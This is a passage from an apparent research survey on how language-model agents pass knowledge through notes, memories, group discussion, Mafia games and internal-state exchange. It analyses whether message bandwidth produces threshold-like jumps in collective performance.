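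The choice of worlds may also inflate these figures. Some of the ten were probably chosen because the note chain happened to score badly there, and it would score higher in new runs even without an archive. The effect was smaller but still large across all 56 worlds, where this problem does not arise. There, the archive recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64 marks, or 61%.

The loss depends on how hard a world is for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. For GPT-6 Astra, the losses were 0.09, 0.65 and 0.56. The four weaker models lost relatively little in worlds with indicators to decipher, where they learned little even with their full history, and most in worlds that the two strongest models found easy. Liu concludes that a model loses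 most on what it can only just learn, so a stronger model has its largest losses in harder worlds. The measure partly guarantees this pattern, because a model that learns nothing can't lose any learning, and one that works out a world in its first life can put the answer in its first note.

### Evidence that no single agent could interpret

GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30% of the facts correctly after the first life and 50% from the fifth life on. A fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time. But when a fact was missing, the next writer supplied it only 14% of the time. If these rates applied equally to all facts, the share x of facts in the notes would stop rising when gains equalled losses:

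0.14 × (1 − x) = 0.11 × x,

which gives x = 56%. Starting from 30%, the notes would reach 48% after the fifth life, close to the 50% that Liu measured.

The chain therefore has a plateau but no critical value, much like the earlier chain in which each agent adds a fixed number of facts. Raising the survival rate from 89% to 95% would lift the plateau to 74%, and doubling the discovery rate from 14% to 28% would lift it to 72%. Helping agents understand more from each life would thus raise the plateau about as much as making their notes more faithful. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the highest loss, reading the archive doubled the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol supplied missing facts, from 8% to 16%, and raised the share of facts in late notes from 24% to 47%.

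A true threshold would require agents to discover more when they inherit more. This may happen to some extent, since an agent that knows what ends a life can survive longer and see more. But agents also find facts without any help, which would make any threshold less sharp. Each world also has at most eight facts, so knowledge cannot keep multiplying for long.

The losses also have a different cause than in the model by Prystawski and colleagues, where learners always know what their evidence implies and lose information only in the channel. In Liu's worlds, an observation may be useless until another one explains it. A lamp pattern from the second life and a failed dial setting from the fifth might together reveal the rule, but no writer in the note chain sees both unless an earlier writer thought the pattern worth mentioning. A language model writes down its conclusions and guesses, whereas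 a perfect Bayesian learner would pass on how plausible every possible rule had become. The chain is therefore limited partly by what each writer has understood, which is the point of the paper's title.

The contents of the notes mostly support this account. On the ten high-loss worlds, only 16% of the claims in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes were true rules, while 18% were false and 65% described a single game. So the notes did contain observations, but few fit into 300 characters, and writers may not have chosen the ones that mattered. Changing the instructions for writing notes hardly helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when told to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when told to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

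Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built agents that come closer to the Bayesian ideal. Each agent keeps 20 candidate theories of how a video game works, written as small programs. When it receives advice, it estimates how likely a player who believed each theory would be to write those words, and adjusts each theory's plausibility to match. Chains of ten such agents, with two lives each, improved over the generations. But each agent bases its advice only on its most plausible theory, so its successor does not learn which other theories were still plausible.

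### Do longer notes produce a jump?

Liu also changed the length limit. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its ten high-loss worlds, where the single agent scored 4.24.

| Limit in characters | Note chain | Archive chain |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Plotted without a figure | – |
| 300 | 1.65 | 3.47 |
| 600 | 2.48 | – |
| 1,500 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| 3,000 | 3.65 | – |

Longer notes clearly raise the note chain's score, by 0.28 marks per 100 characters between 300 and 600 characters and by 0.15 per 100 between 600 and 1,500. Beyond 1,500 characters, the score stops rising. Lengthening the notes from 300 to 1,500 characters also raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 3.10 to 3.97 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 1.56 to 2.31. Each of these two models was tested on its own ten worlds.

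These points cannot reveal a threshold. A smooth curve that levels off at 3.95 passes within 0.3 marks of all four of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, but so would a curve that jumps by a whole mark at 1,000 characters, where there were no measurements. The scores are also uncertain. The archive's estimated advantage on the same ten worlds is 1.82 marks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.42. At 1,500 characters, the note chain scored higher than the archive chain, whose writers had more evidence, which suggests that differences of 0.3 or 0.4 marks may be due to chance. If the 1.65 comes from the runs that Liu used to pick the worlds, it is probably too low, which would make the first step smaller than it looks.

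Averaging over ten worlds could also hide jumps that occur at different note lengths in different worlds, and Liu did not test whether the rise becomes sharper in chains of more than eight agents. If scores rise in a straight line between 300 and 600 characters, the extra 30 characters in the example that opened the discussion of message bandwidth would add 0.08 marks, far too little for this experiment to detect.

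Raising the note limit from 300 to 1,500 characters made no difference in the archive chain, because its writers did not need the note to store observations. Liu suggests that a longer note helps the ordinary chain by substituting for the record that chain lacks. How much a group gains from more bandwidth can therefore depend on what else its members can look up.

### Summaries of summaries

Repeated summarising also loses facts that the writer did not have to work out. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) had a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) read a long document containing twelve facts. When the model regularly replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end, and recall was lowest when it summarised most often. It recalled about 95% when it kept the whole text in an archive and looked up the relevant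 part when asked. The archive stored far more text, so the comparison shows the value of keeping the original, not of using the same space better. Larger models probably write better summaries, but even a survival rate of 89% per note, as in Liu's chains, leaves only 44% of facts after seven handoffs if no agent rediscovers them.

A chain can avoid this decay by adding to its notes without rewriting them. *ConCise* (2026), a method for answering questions in several rounds of searching, uses this rule. It argues on theoretical grounds that each rewriting can only lose information about earlier findings, unless later rounds find them again, and that findings left unrewritten do not decay. However, adding without rewriting makes the notes longer. If each agent added 300 characters, the eighth would inherit 2,100, which is already more than GPT-6.1 Sol seemed to need.

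Rewriting can also destroy knowledge suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that rewrote its notes after every step. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes. The drop was abrupt, but a small change in bandwidth did not cause it, because the model removed more than 99% of the text without being required to.

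A rewritten note can still help. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, let agents revise a single note of at most 2,048 tokens every four tasks, using their recent failures. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than without a note, averaged over two models and two series of programming and command-line tasks. More elaborate methods of self-improvement did no better and used about three times as many tokens. The researchers did not vary the length of the note.

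Passing on the full record has drawbacks too. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) studied single handoffs of programming tasks and found that short notes sometimes left out the exact test command the next agent needed. Full logs kept such details, but some agents wasted effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence.

### How much memory should an agent inherit?

Agents can also inherit a list of lessons. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which a model extracts one to three lessons from each task it attempts and merges duplicates into guidelines. The same model then gets some or all of the guidelines and attempts 168 new tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments.

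| Model | Number of guidelines | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0, 12, 19, 47, 191 | 79.8%, 82.7%, 83.9%, 85.7%, 89.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0, 29, 164 | 87.8%, 88.4%, 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0, 24, about 29, 199 | 39.9%, 53.6%, 55.4%, 51.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improves steadily, though the gain per guideline shrinks. The first 12 guidelines add 2.9 points and the last 144 add 3.6. The GLM-5.3-Flash results give no sign of a threshold, even though 29 guidelines hardly help and 164 help a good deal. A straight line from 0 to 164 guidelines would predict 88.8% at 29, close to the actual 88.4%.

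Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a weak model can do worse with more memory. The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence for the gains. gpt-oss-120b's result with all 199 guidelines is seven tasks below its best, and the researchers treat differences of up to about five as noise. The system also chose some of the 29 guidelines to suit each task, so they differed from the full list in relevance as well as number. And because each model writes its own guidelines, a weak model's long list may contain worse advice.

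The design of the memory can matter more when space is short. In *FlexA-Mem* (2026), a memory that can recover pieces of the original text was 25.9% more accurate than one called A-Mem when both had 4,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, A-Mem was slightly more accurate (88.6% versus 85.7%).

In these tests, agents inherit lessons from one round of experience, so the effects of memory size cannot compound. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to a test across generations. Its agents updated their memories over ten rounds, and the researchers varied how many past attempts an agent retrieved for each task. Success on household tasks was 86.0% with one attempt, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. On shopping tasks it was 46.0%, 54.0% and 48.7%. Retrieving five attempts worked best on both kinds of task, but three widely spaced values cannot show how sharply success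 changes between them.

### When agents inherit mistakes

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in how mistakes persist. Suppose an agent stores the false rule that a shop's cheapest item is always the right one. The rule shapes the agent's next purchases. When the agent later draws lessons from the record of those purchases, it may learn the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. The researchers call this error reproduction.

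One study compared agents that stored the rules they inferred with agents that kept only records of their attempts, worked out guidance from those records when needed, and then discarded it. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings tested. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks, where the model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance, 26.7% when it stored it, and 29.3% with no memory at all. As in Liu's chains, agents did better when they could return to the evidence than when they relied on earlier conclusions.

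Checking conclusions before storing them can also help. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small language models solve mathematical problems, and a solution enters their shared memory only if the other three models accept it. The models then train on the stored solutions, so they inherit knowledge through their parameters as well as through text. To see why unanimity helps, suppose that half of all solutions are right, and that each of the three checkers independently accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. All three accept 73% of the right solutions but only 0.8% of the wrong ones, so about 99% of the stored solutions are right.

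With checks on the quality of the knowledge the models shared, average accuracy on four sets of test questions rose from 41.5% to 54.8%. Without the checks it was 37.8%, lower than before the models had learned from one another. So shared knowledge helped or harmed the group depending on its quality. But Zhuang only switched the checks on or off and did not vary the size of the messages, so the result does not show how good the checks must be or whether the change from harm to benefit is sudden.

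Errors could also have a threshold, at the point where each false rule leads on average to one new false rule. Wang and colleagues call a rule suspect if agents that retrieved it did worse. They found that rules derived under the influence of a suspect rule were usually more likely to be suspect, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents could also do worse because their tasks were harder, and the researchers caution that their data cannot establish a threshold. In a simple chain, each note has one reader, so a false statement has at most one copy in the next note. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes repeated false statements 60% of the time, and only 6% of the facts in its late notes were wrong. But in a shared memory with many readers, several agents can act on the same false rule, and each can derive a new false rule from the results.

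## Do groups of AI agents in discussion show a threshold?

Agents in a discussion can read dozens of statements at once, some from speakers who may want to mislead them, whereas an agent in a chain reads one note. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, play the party game Mafia in groups of 8 to 100. They varied how many statements each player read. After every game, the players wrote strategy notes for the next one, so the 7,416 games cover both group discussion and learning over generations.

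A few players form the mafia and know one another. The others are citizens, known as the town, who know only their own roles. Each day every living player makes a public statement of at most 80 words. Then they all vote at once, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The next morning everyone learns whether that player was mafia and who voted for whom. Each night the mafia remove one citizen. The town wins when no mafia remain, and the mafia win when they outnumber the citizens.

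### What happens when everyone votes blindly

Suppose one of eight players is mafia and all votes are random. Two players leave every 24 hours, so the group votes with eight, six, four and finally two players. The mafia member wins by surviving all four votes, which has a probability of 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived a general formula, which gives three mafia among 16 players a 58% chance of winning. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, showed that the number of mafia in a fair game grows only as the square root of the number of players, and six or seven are enough for a fair game with 100 players.

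If m of the n living players are mafia, a blind vote removes one of them with probability m/n. Huang and Xiao measure how far real votes depart from this with a number θ, the tilt:

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(m / (n − m)) + θ,

where q is the chance that the vote removes a mafia member. A positive tilt favours the town. With three mafia among 16 players, a tilt of 0.62 raises that chance from 19% to 30%.

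The tilt helps with the scoring problem that makes some jumps misleading. A small advantage in each vote compounds over a game, and larger societies vote more often, so win rates alone could make the same improvement in judgement look more sudden in them. For example, raising the tilt from 0 to 0.1 adds about 5 percentage points to the town's chance of winning with 16 players, but 8 points with 100.

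### Speaking at once or in turn

In broadcast societies, all players wrote their statements simultaneously and then read everyone else's. In sequential societies, players spoke one at a time, after hearing the earlier speakers. In silent societies, players voted without making statements. Huang and Xiao gave matching societies the same roles to make the comparisons fair.

Societies with broadcast had a higher tilt than silent ones in all nine tested combinations of players and mafia, by 0.35 to 1.05. The groups ranged from 8 to 46 players. With five mafia among 46 players, the town won 70% of broadcast games and 29% of silent ones. Silent societies did worse than blind voting in six of the nine combinations, probably because the mafia could coordinate their votes and choose whom to remove at night. The value of talk is therefore the difference in tilt between matched societies, rather than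 how far a society's tilt is above zero.

Societies whose players took turns lost most of the advantage that broadcast societies had over silent ones. These sequential societies did clearly worse than broadcast ones in seven combinations and clearly better than silent ones in only three. The players' first games, before they had any notes, show one reason. In broadcast games, 91% of citizens but only 30% of mafia said they were citizens. With three mafia among 16 players, about 2.1 mafia and 1.2 citizens would not make this claim, so a player who didn't make it would have a 64% chance of being mafia. The first vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with 4.3 expected by chance.

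When players spoke in turn, the mafia could copy the claim. Only 2% of mafia members made the claim when nobody had made it before them, but 39% did after hearing it three times. The group then picked a mafia member in the first vote in only one of 23 games. Across sequential societies, later speakers focused on whoever had spoken first, and the group voted that player out 1.66 times as often as chance would predict. Votes with at least 75% of ballots against one player were about as common as in broadcast societies, but they hit the mafia 1.08 times as often as blind votes would, compared with 2.53 times under broadcast.

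Speaking order also matters in cooperative discussions, but there the first speaker gains influence instead of suspicion. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), one strong and two weak language models debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. When the strong model and the weak ones initially disagreed and the group settled on one of their answers, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last, and both were higher than the 62.3% it scored alone. When it spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable restored about half of its lost influence. Order had these effects even though the number of statements stayed the same, so an experiment that changes bandwidth also has to keep the speaking order fixed.

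### How many statements does a player need?

Huang and Xiao measure bandwidth as k, the number of other players' statements each player reads per day. It resembles the communication degree in a group search, except that the software draws a new random sample for each player every day. To see how k affects performance, they took one set of notes at each of six society sizes, switched off further learning and ran the same notes at different values of k.

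At middle group sizes, the tilt crossed zero at about five to seven statements a day, or roughly 1.3 per mafia member. At three of the six sizes, it never crossed zero. The data are not enough to determine whether the crossing point stays constant or grows with the number of players, the square root of that number, or the number of mafia members, and Huang and Xiao do not claim a law for it.

The point where the tilt crosses zero is also not a threshold in the strict sense, because a smooth curve can cross zero anywhere. The fitted line in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, crossed it at 45% accuracy. Here, silent societies often start below zero because the mafia have ways to steer the vote, and the tilt crosses zero where the benefit of reading cancels this advantage. Small differences also could not compound over generations, because the notes stayed the same.

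In larger societies, a little communication could be worse than none. The table shows how much tilt differed from its level under silence, with 95% confidence intervals, for societies that wrote and inherited notes under each limit.

| Statements read per day | 46 players, 5 mafia | 70 players, 6 mafia | Town wins with 70 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 of 40 |
| 8 | +0.23 (−0.16 to +0.61) | −0.47 (−0.71 to −0.23) | 10 of 40 |
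| 12 | +0.39 (−0.14 to +0.88) | −0.30 (−0.64 to +0.01) | 18 of 40 |
| All | +0.80 (+0.30 to +1.29) | Too long for the context window | – |

With 70 players, only the harm at eight statements is statistically clear. At 12 statements, votes were less accurate on average than in silence, but the town won slightly more games because its accuracy recovered near the end, when most games are decided. The difference between the two group sizes is better supported than most of the individual results. The effect of reading eight statements was 0.70 lower with 70 players than with 46 (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.15). However, each condition with 70 players followed a single line of societies, and lines with identical rules sometimes developed quite differently.

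Agents in the largest societies could not read everything. In a game with 100 players, one agent that read 20 statements a day filled its 200,000-token context window by day 38. Even when the messages fit and none is wrong, more bandwidth can lower performance. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that if an agent reads and reasons within one token budget, reading more of other agents' messages leaves fewer tokens for its own reasoning.

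### Why limited talk might do harm

A little communication also does harm in the model by Prystawski and colleagues, but there the harm comes from the channel, which can turn an honest sender's tentative belief into a confident and wrong one. In Mafia, statements arrive word for word, but players see only a sample of them. At the start of a game with 70 players, a citizen that reads eight statements sees an average of 0.7 written by mafia and has a 46% chance of seeing none. A citizen that still treats those eight statements as good grounds for a vote makes a mistake similar to that of the overconfident learners, but Huang and Xiao did not test whether this happens.

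Talking can also do harm in Mafia because the adversaries listen. In broadcast societies, citizens who had announced their role were removed by the mafia 1.37 times as often as chance would predict. One variant of the game included a detective, a citizen who secretly learned one player's true role each night. Detectives who announced themselves were killed the next night in 40 of 46 cases, and having a detective did not measurably raise the town's win rate (65% versus 61%). A learner in the cultural model could protect itself by ignoring poor messages, but citizens in Mafia could judge every message perfectly and still lose by talking, since the mafia may learn from each statement whom to remove.

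The timing of the damage seems to fit players reading too much into a few statements better than the mafia gradually removing the most useful citizens. In societies with 70 players, limited talk did the most damage in the first ten days, and the effect was no longer clear after day 20. If gradual removal were the cause, the damage should have grown. However, the analysis by day was exploratory. A direct test could show all citizens the same eight statements, or replace those statements with irrelevant ones.

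### Sixty generations of notes

After each game, every agent saw the complete record and everyone's role, then rewrote its notes for its successor, which might get a different role. The notes had no strict length limit, unlike those in Liu's note chains, and averaged between 430 and 1,054 words. Some societies continued for 60 generations, but their results did not steadily improve.

To test whether the notes helped, Huang and Xiao gave notes from the sixtieth generation to new societies of 16 players with three mafia, and blank notes to other societies. With blank notes, the town won 31 of 40 broadcast games, with a tilt of 1.36. All six sets of inherited notes scored lower, five of them by a statistically clear margin. On average, notes from broadcast societies lowered the tilt by 1.37, to about the level of blind voting.

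The share of citizens who announced their role on the first day, the players' most useful signal, fell from 91% to 21% by the second and third generations and later settled at 13%, while almost no mafia made the claim. With three mafia among 16 players, a player who made no claim then had a 21% chance of being mafia, barely above the 19% for a random player. The mutual information between a player's role and whether they made a claim fell from about 0.21 bits in the first games to about 0.03 bits later, although the limit on statements had not changed.

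Keeping quiet hurt the town, but it may have been sensible for each citizen because the mafia tended to remove those who spoke up. However, the lesson to keep quiet appeared early in the notes of only nine of 56 chains, and citizens whose notes contained nothing about claims also stopped making them. Having notes of any kind might therefore have changed how the agents behaved.

The result is harder to interpret than a failure in a cooperative game, because both sides inherited notes. A town may do worse because the mafia have learned to play better, so the score measures the balance between the sides, not their total knowledge. The findings also come from one small model with extended reasoning switched off. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the mafia in a 30-game trial, the town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points.

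### Consensus by luck or by bias

A group without adversaries can also reach a consensus that reflects no knowledge. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this in naming games, where agents repeatedly name the same object, remember what they have heard and have no reason to prefer one label over another. Suppose a speaker finds labels A and B equally good but has to pick one, and happens to say A. The listener treats this as evidence for A and becomes more likely to say A itself. These chance choices accumulate until everyone agrees. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, after the random drift of gene frequencies in a population.

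In Tanaka's model, an agent's belief x gives each label a probability. The speaker draws m labels from its belief, and the message y records their proportions. The listener then moves part of the way towards the message:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy,

where α is how strongly it adapts. The bandwidth is m. With m = 1, a speaker that is completely undecided sounds certain. With many labels per message, its indecision becomes visible, so chance has less influence.

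To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the beliefs of all N agents and adds up the squares of the resulting probabilities. With K labels, this sum U is 1/K if all labels are equally popular and 1 if everyone agrees on one. As long as the agents hold similar beliefs, each interaction raises it on average by about

α² (1 − U) / (mN²).

Doubling the bandwidth therefore halves the speed of drift, and doubling the number of agents cuts it to a quarter.

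Agents may also have a slight bias. If speakers favour one of two labels by a small amount h in log-odds, that label wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

In a group of ten agents with α = 0.2 and h = 0.02, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.5% of the time. That label wins 73% of games with one label per message, 88% with two and 98% with four. The win rate rises smoothly with bandwidth, so Tanaka describes the change as a crossover rather than a phase transition.

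Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the formula for population size. In groups of N = 2 to 32 agents, drift slowed roughly in proportion to 1/N², and the number of interactions before consensus grew roughly as N². In a separate game with the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 GPT-4o agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. In a much smaller test of bandwidth, four GPT-4o agents exchanged m labels at a time, with m ranging from 1 to 4 and ten runs at each value. Early drift fell roughly as 1/m. Tanaka did not use language models to test whether greater bandwidth makes the favoured label win more often.

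"Cat" was a more predictable answer than "Dog", but not a better one. Amplifying a shared bias helps a group if the bias points towards the truth, but otherwise makes the group reliably wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) warns that when three agents agree, they may have three pieces of evidence, or two may have copied the third. Groups can also fail to combine the facts their members hold. Chu and Shen cite tests of 15 language models in which groups with information split among their members reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent with all the information reached 80.7%.

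Chance can still decide the outcome in large groups. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs one after another. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Different songs became popular in parallel groups of 720 agents, and the first 30 agents' choices usually predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents that chose independently. This does not contradict Tanaka's formula, because each message in the naming game reaches one listener, whereas each recommendation changed a count that all later agents saw. More capable models were less prone to herding.

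### When reading more makes a wrong consensus possible

Agents that follow majorities can produce a true threshold. Imagine a large group discussing a yes-or-no question in rounds. In each round, every agent has a 10% chance of working out the right answer by itself, and otherwise copies one randomly chosen agent. The share of agents that are right goes from x to 0.1 + 0.9x, so it approaches 100% from any start. Now let agents read three others and adopt the majority view:

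x′ = 0.1 + 0.9(3x² − 2x³).

If more than a third of the agents start with the right answer, the group still approaches 100%. If fewer than a third do, it settles at 17%. Reading three messages instead of one makes a lasting wrong consensus possible.

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict such a threshold for real language models. Using 31,824 separate queries, Fukushima measured how copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, judged factual claims after reading different numbers of messages for and against them. The chance of a right answer followed an S-shaped function of the weighted messages, and each message counted for less when there were more of them. Fukushima then predicted that in groups of 32, no wrong consensus could last if agents read messages from an average of fewer than 6.4 of the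 31 others.

The prediction failed. In 1,414 group discussions, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28–45% of the time when three quarters of the agents started out right. The wording of a claim biased the model towards one answer before it read any messages, and this bias was less favourable to the correct answer in the claims the groups discussed than in those used for the calculation. When Fukushima included each claim's bias, the same message weights reproduced the results.

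A second model, Qwen3 8B, did have tipping points where Fukushima had computed them. These are critical shares of agents that start out right, and they depended only weakly on how many messages each agent read. So there is evidence that a discussion can tip on its members' initial opinions, but not that a small increase in reading tips it. Fukushima expected groups to do better below 6.4 sources, whereas the Mafia towns did better than blind voting above five to seven statements, so the effects are opposite even though the figures are similar.

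Any change in how agents conform may also happen at very low bandwidth. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), small models in groups of ten each read the reasoning of two, four or nine others. Conformity was already high when they read only two. Debate was never more accurate than letting agents revise their answers alone, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Whether conformity rises gradually or jumps between zero and two messages remains unknown.

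### Enough bits, but no code

A group may fail to benefit from a channel because its members never work out how to use it. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error, not language models. In their main task, two robot arms hold a bar and must carry it to one of four places, but only one arm knows which. At each step, that arm can send one of four symbols to the other arm, so each message can carry up to 2 bits, exactly enough to name the place.

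When the researchers programmed the sender to name the target region and trained the receiver to respond, the arms succeeded 94% of the time on average over 25 training runs. When both arms had to learn a code, they succeeded 56% of the time, not significantly more than the 49% they managed without communicating. Average success over the middle half of the runs was 100%, 48% and 37%, respectively. Both kinds of sender had the same four symbols, so lack of bandwidth cannot explain why the arms did worse when they had to learn a code.

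Chauhan and Bera then started new training runs using the parameters from the runs with the programmed sender. The receiver already understood a code, but the sender had to learn one. Success rose to 86%. The channel could evidently support a useful code, and further training did not destroy it, so the main difficulty was finding the code. The size of the improvement is less informative because the new runs also inherited movement skills and had twice as much training in total. They tested only one family of learning algorithms, and one alternative way of training the channel raised success from 56% to 69%.

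The value of the channel also depended on what the robots could learn without it. When two simulated humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, they succeeded nearly every time without messages, because each could sense where the other was going. When a flying robot had to direct a ground vehicle that it never touched, learned codes worked 98% of the time. But each pair had developed its own code, and when Chauhan and Bera matched senders with receivers from different runs, success fell to 14%.

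Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they start with a shared language. They can still lack a convention that makes a particular message informative. The Mafia players began with such a convention and lost it within two generations. An experiment that raises only the message limit could therefore show no gain even though the extra capacity is useful. It could also show a sudden gain because the agents happened to find a convention that would have worked at the lower limit too.

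## What changes when agents exchange internal states instead of text?

Agents that exchange internal states instead of text can send messages thousands of times larger. If text keeps groups just below a threshold for abrupt gains in collective learning, such an increase should take them far past it.

### Activations and caches

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 36). After each layer, the token is represented by a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then outputs one token, and a reader never sees how likely the others were.

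Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens. For every token it has read, it keeps a list of numbers called a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the current one, and another called a value, which holds what the token contributes. The model stores these lists in its key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as if it had read the same text, as long as both run the same model. Different models need some way to combine their caches. *Think Before You Speak* (2026), for example, takes a weighted average of the two. None of this works with models that companies offer only through a text interface.

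A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times the maximum for one text token. The cache of Qwen3-8B takes up 144 kibibytes per token, according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). That is about 1.2 million bits, 18 times the capacity of the vector.

A cache holds far less usable information than its size suggests. If both agents run the same model, the receiver could compute everything in a document's cache by reading the document. But the cache for one piece of text can also hold information from the text before it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read some examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache. With only the question's part left, accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% when the examples' part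 was kept.

### One vector in place of a sentence

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, sent a single vector between two copies of the same Llama model. They paused the receiver at its 26th layer, replaced the activation of its last token with the sender's, and let it continue. In one game, the sender reads that Alice is at the Acropolis, and the receiver has to name the country she is in. In another, the sender reads news about three companies, and the receiver has to invest in one.

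| What the receiver gets | Country, 3B model | Country, 8B model | Investment, 3B model | Investment, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 39% | 54% |
| Text message | 69% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| Activation | 78% | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| Everything the sender read | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any message at all. Naming one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, and choosing among three companies takes about 1.6 bits, so a short sentence had more than enough room for either answer. The agents that exchanged text must have lost points because the sender wrote the wrong thing or the receiver misused the message.

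Ramesh and Li also gave a 3B and an 8B model the same questions from seven standard tests. Sending an activation beat a two-round debate in text on five tests, tied on one, and did worse on school mathematics (64% versus 75%), perhaps because a debate gives models more room to work through a problem. The largest relative gain, 27%, was a rise from 37% to 47% on 100 logic questions, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. The saving in computation is clearer. Sending an activation took less than a quarter of the computation of a debate, because the sender processes its prompt once, through only some of its layers, instead of generating a message token by token.

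### How much of the gain comes from training?

Fu and colleagues trained a separate network to merge one model's cache into that of a second model, the receiver. Both models read the same question, but only the receiver answers. In the text version, the first model writes an analysis for the receiver. The table shows their results averaged over four multiple-choice tests, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the first model and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

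| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model, no training | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the receiver, trained network | 46.4% |
| Cache from the other model, trained network | 48.0% |

Caches beat text by 5.4 points, but only the cache system received extra training. The cache system scored 11 points higher than the receiver alone. Training the receiver would have provided 4.6 of those points, merging in a cache from a copy of the same model provided another 4.9, and the second model's knowledge added only 1.5. The cache system was also 3.6 times as fast on one of the tests (0.45 seconds per question versus 1.6), mainly because the text sender first had to write 80 tokens.

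Fu and colleagues also varied the share of the receiver's cache that the network changed. Above 50%, accuracy kept improving as the share grew, and they did not report a jump.

### Whole caches without training

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which four copies of one model work on a question in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Only the solver writes text. Each of the other three feeds its final activation back in as its next input instead of choosing a token, repeats this for a set number of "latent steps", and then passes its whole cache to the next copy.

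Zou and colleagues report that, across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, four agents were on average 2.8% more accurate when they exchanged internal states than when they exchanged text. When specialists reported to a summariser instead, the gain was 4.6%. In both arrangements, exchanging internal states was about four times as fast as exchanging text. Accuracy rose with the number of latent steps (reasoning steps carried out in internal states rather than text) up to about 40 to 80, then levelled off or fell.

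In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on seven of these task types and found no such advantage. They added a control in which the last agent still reads the earlier agents' instructions but gets no latent steps from them.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Earlier agents' instructions only | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Text messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |
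| 20 latent steps per agent | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Zeros in place of the latent steps | 78.9% | 82.6% |

Longer messages reduced accuracy. With the 4B model, accuracy fell gradually, from 79.5% with one latent step to 64.3% with 80. With the 8B model, it dropped from 81.2% with one step to 65.4% with ten. The calculation that converts final activations into inputs caused this steeper drop, which could be mistaken for a threshold. When Yang and colleagues removed the calculation, accuracy stayed between 81% and 82% at every length, so additional steps brought no benefit.

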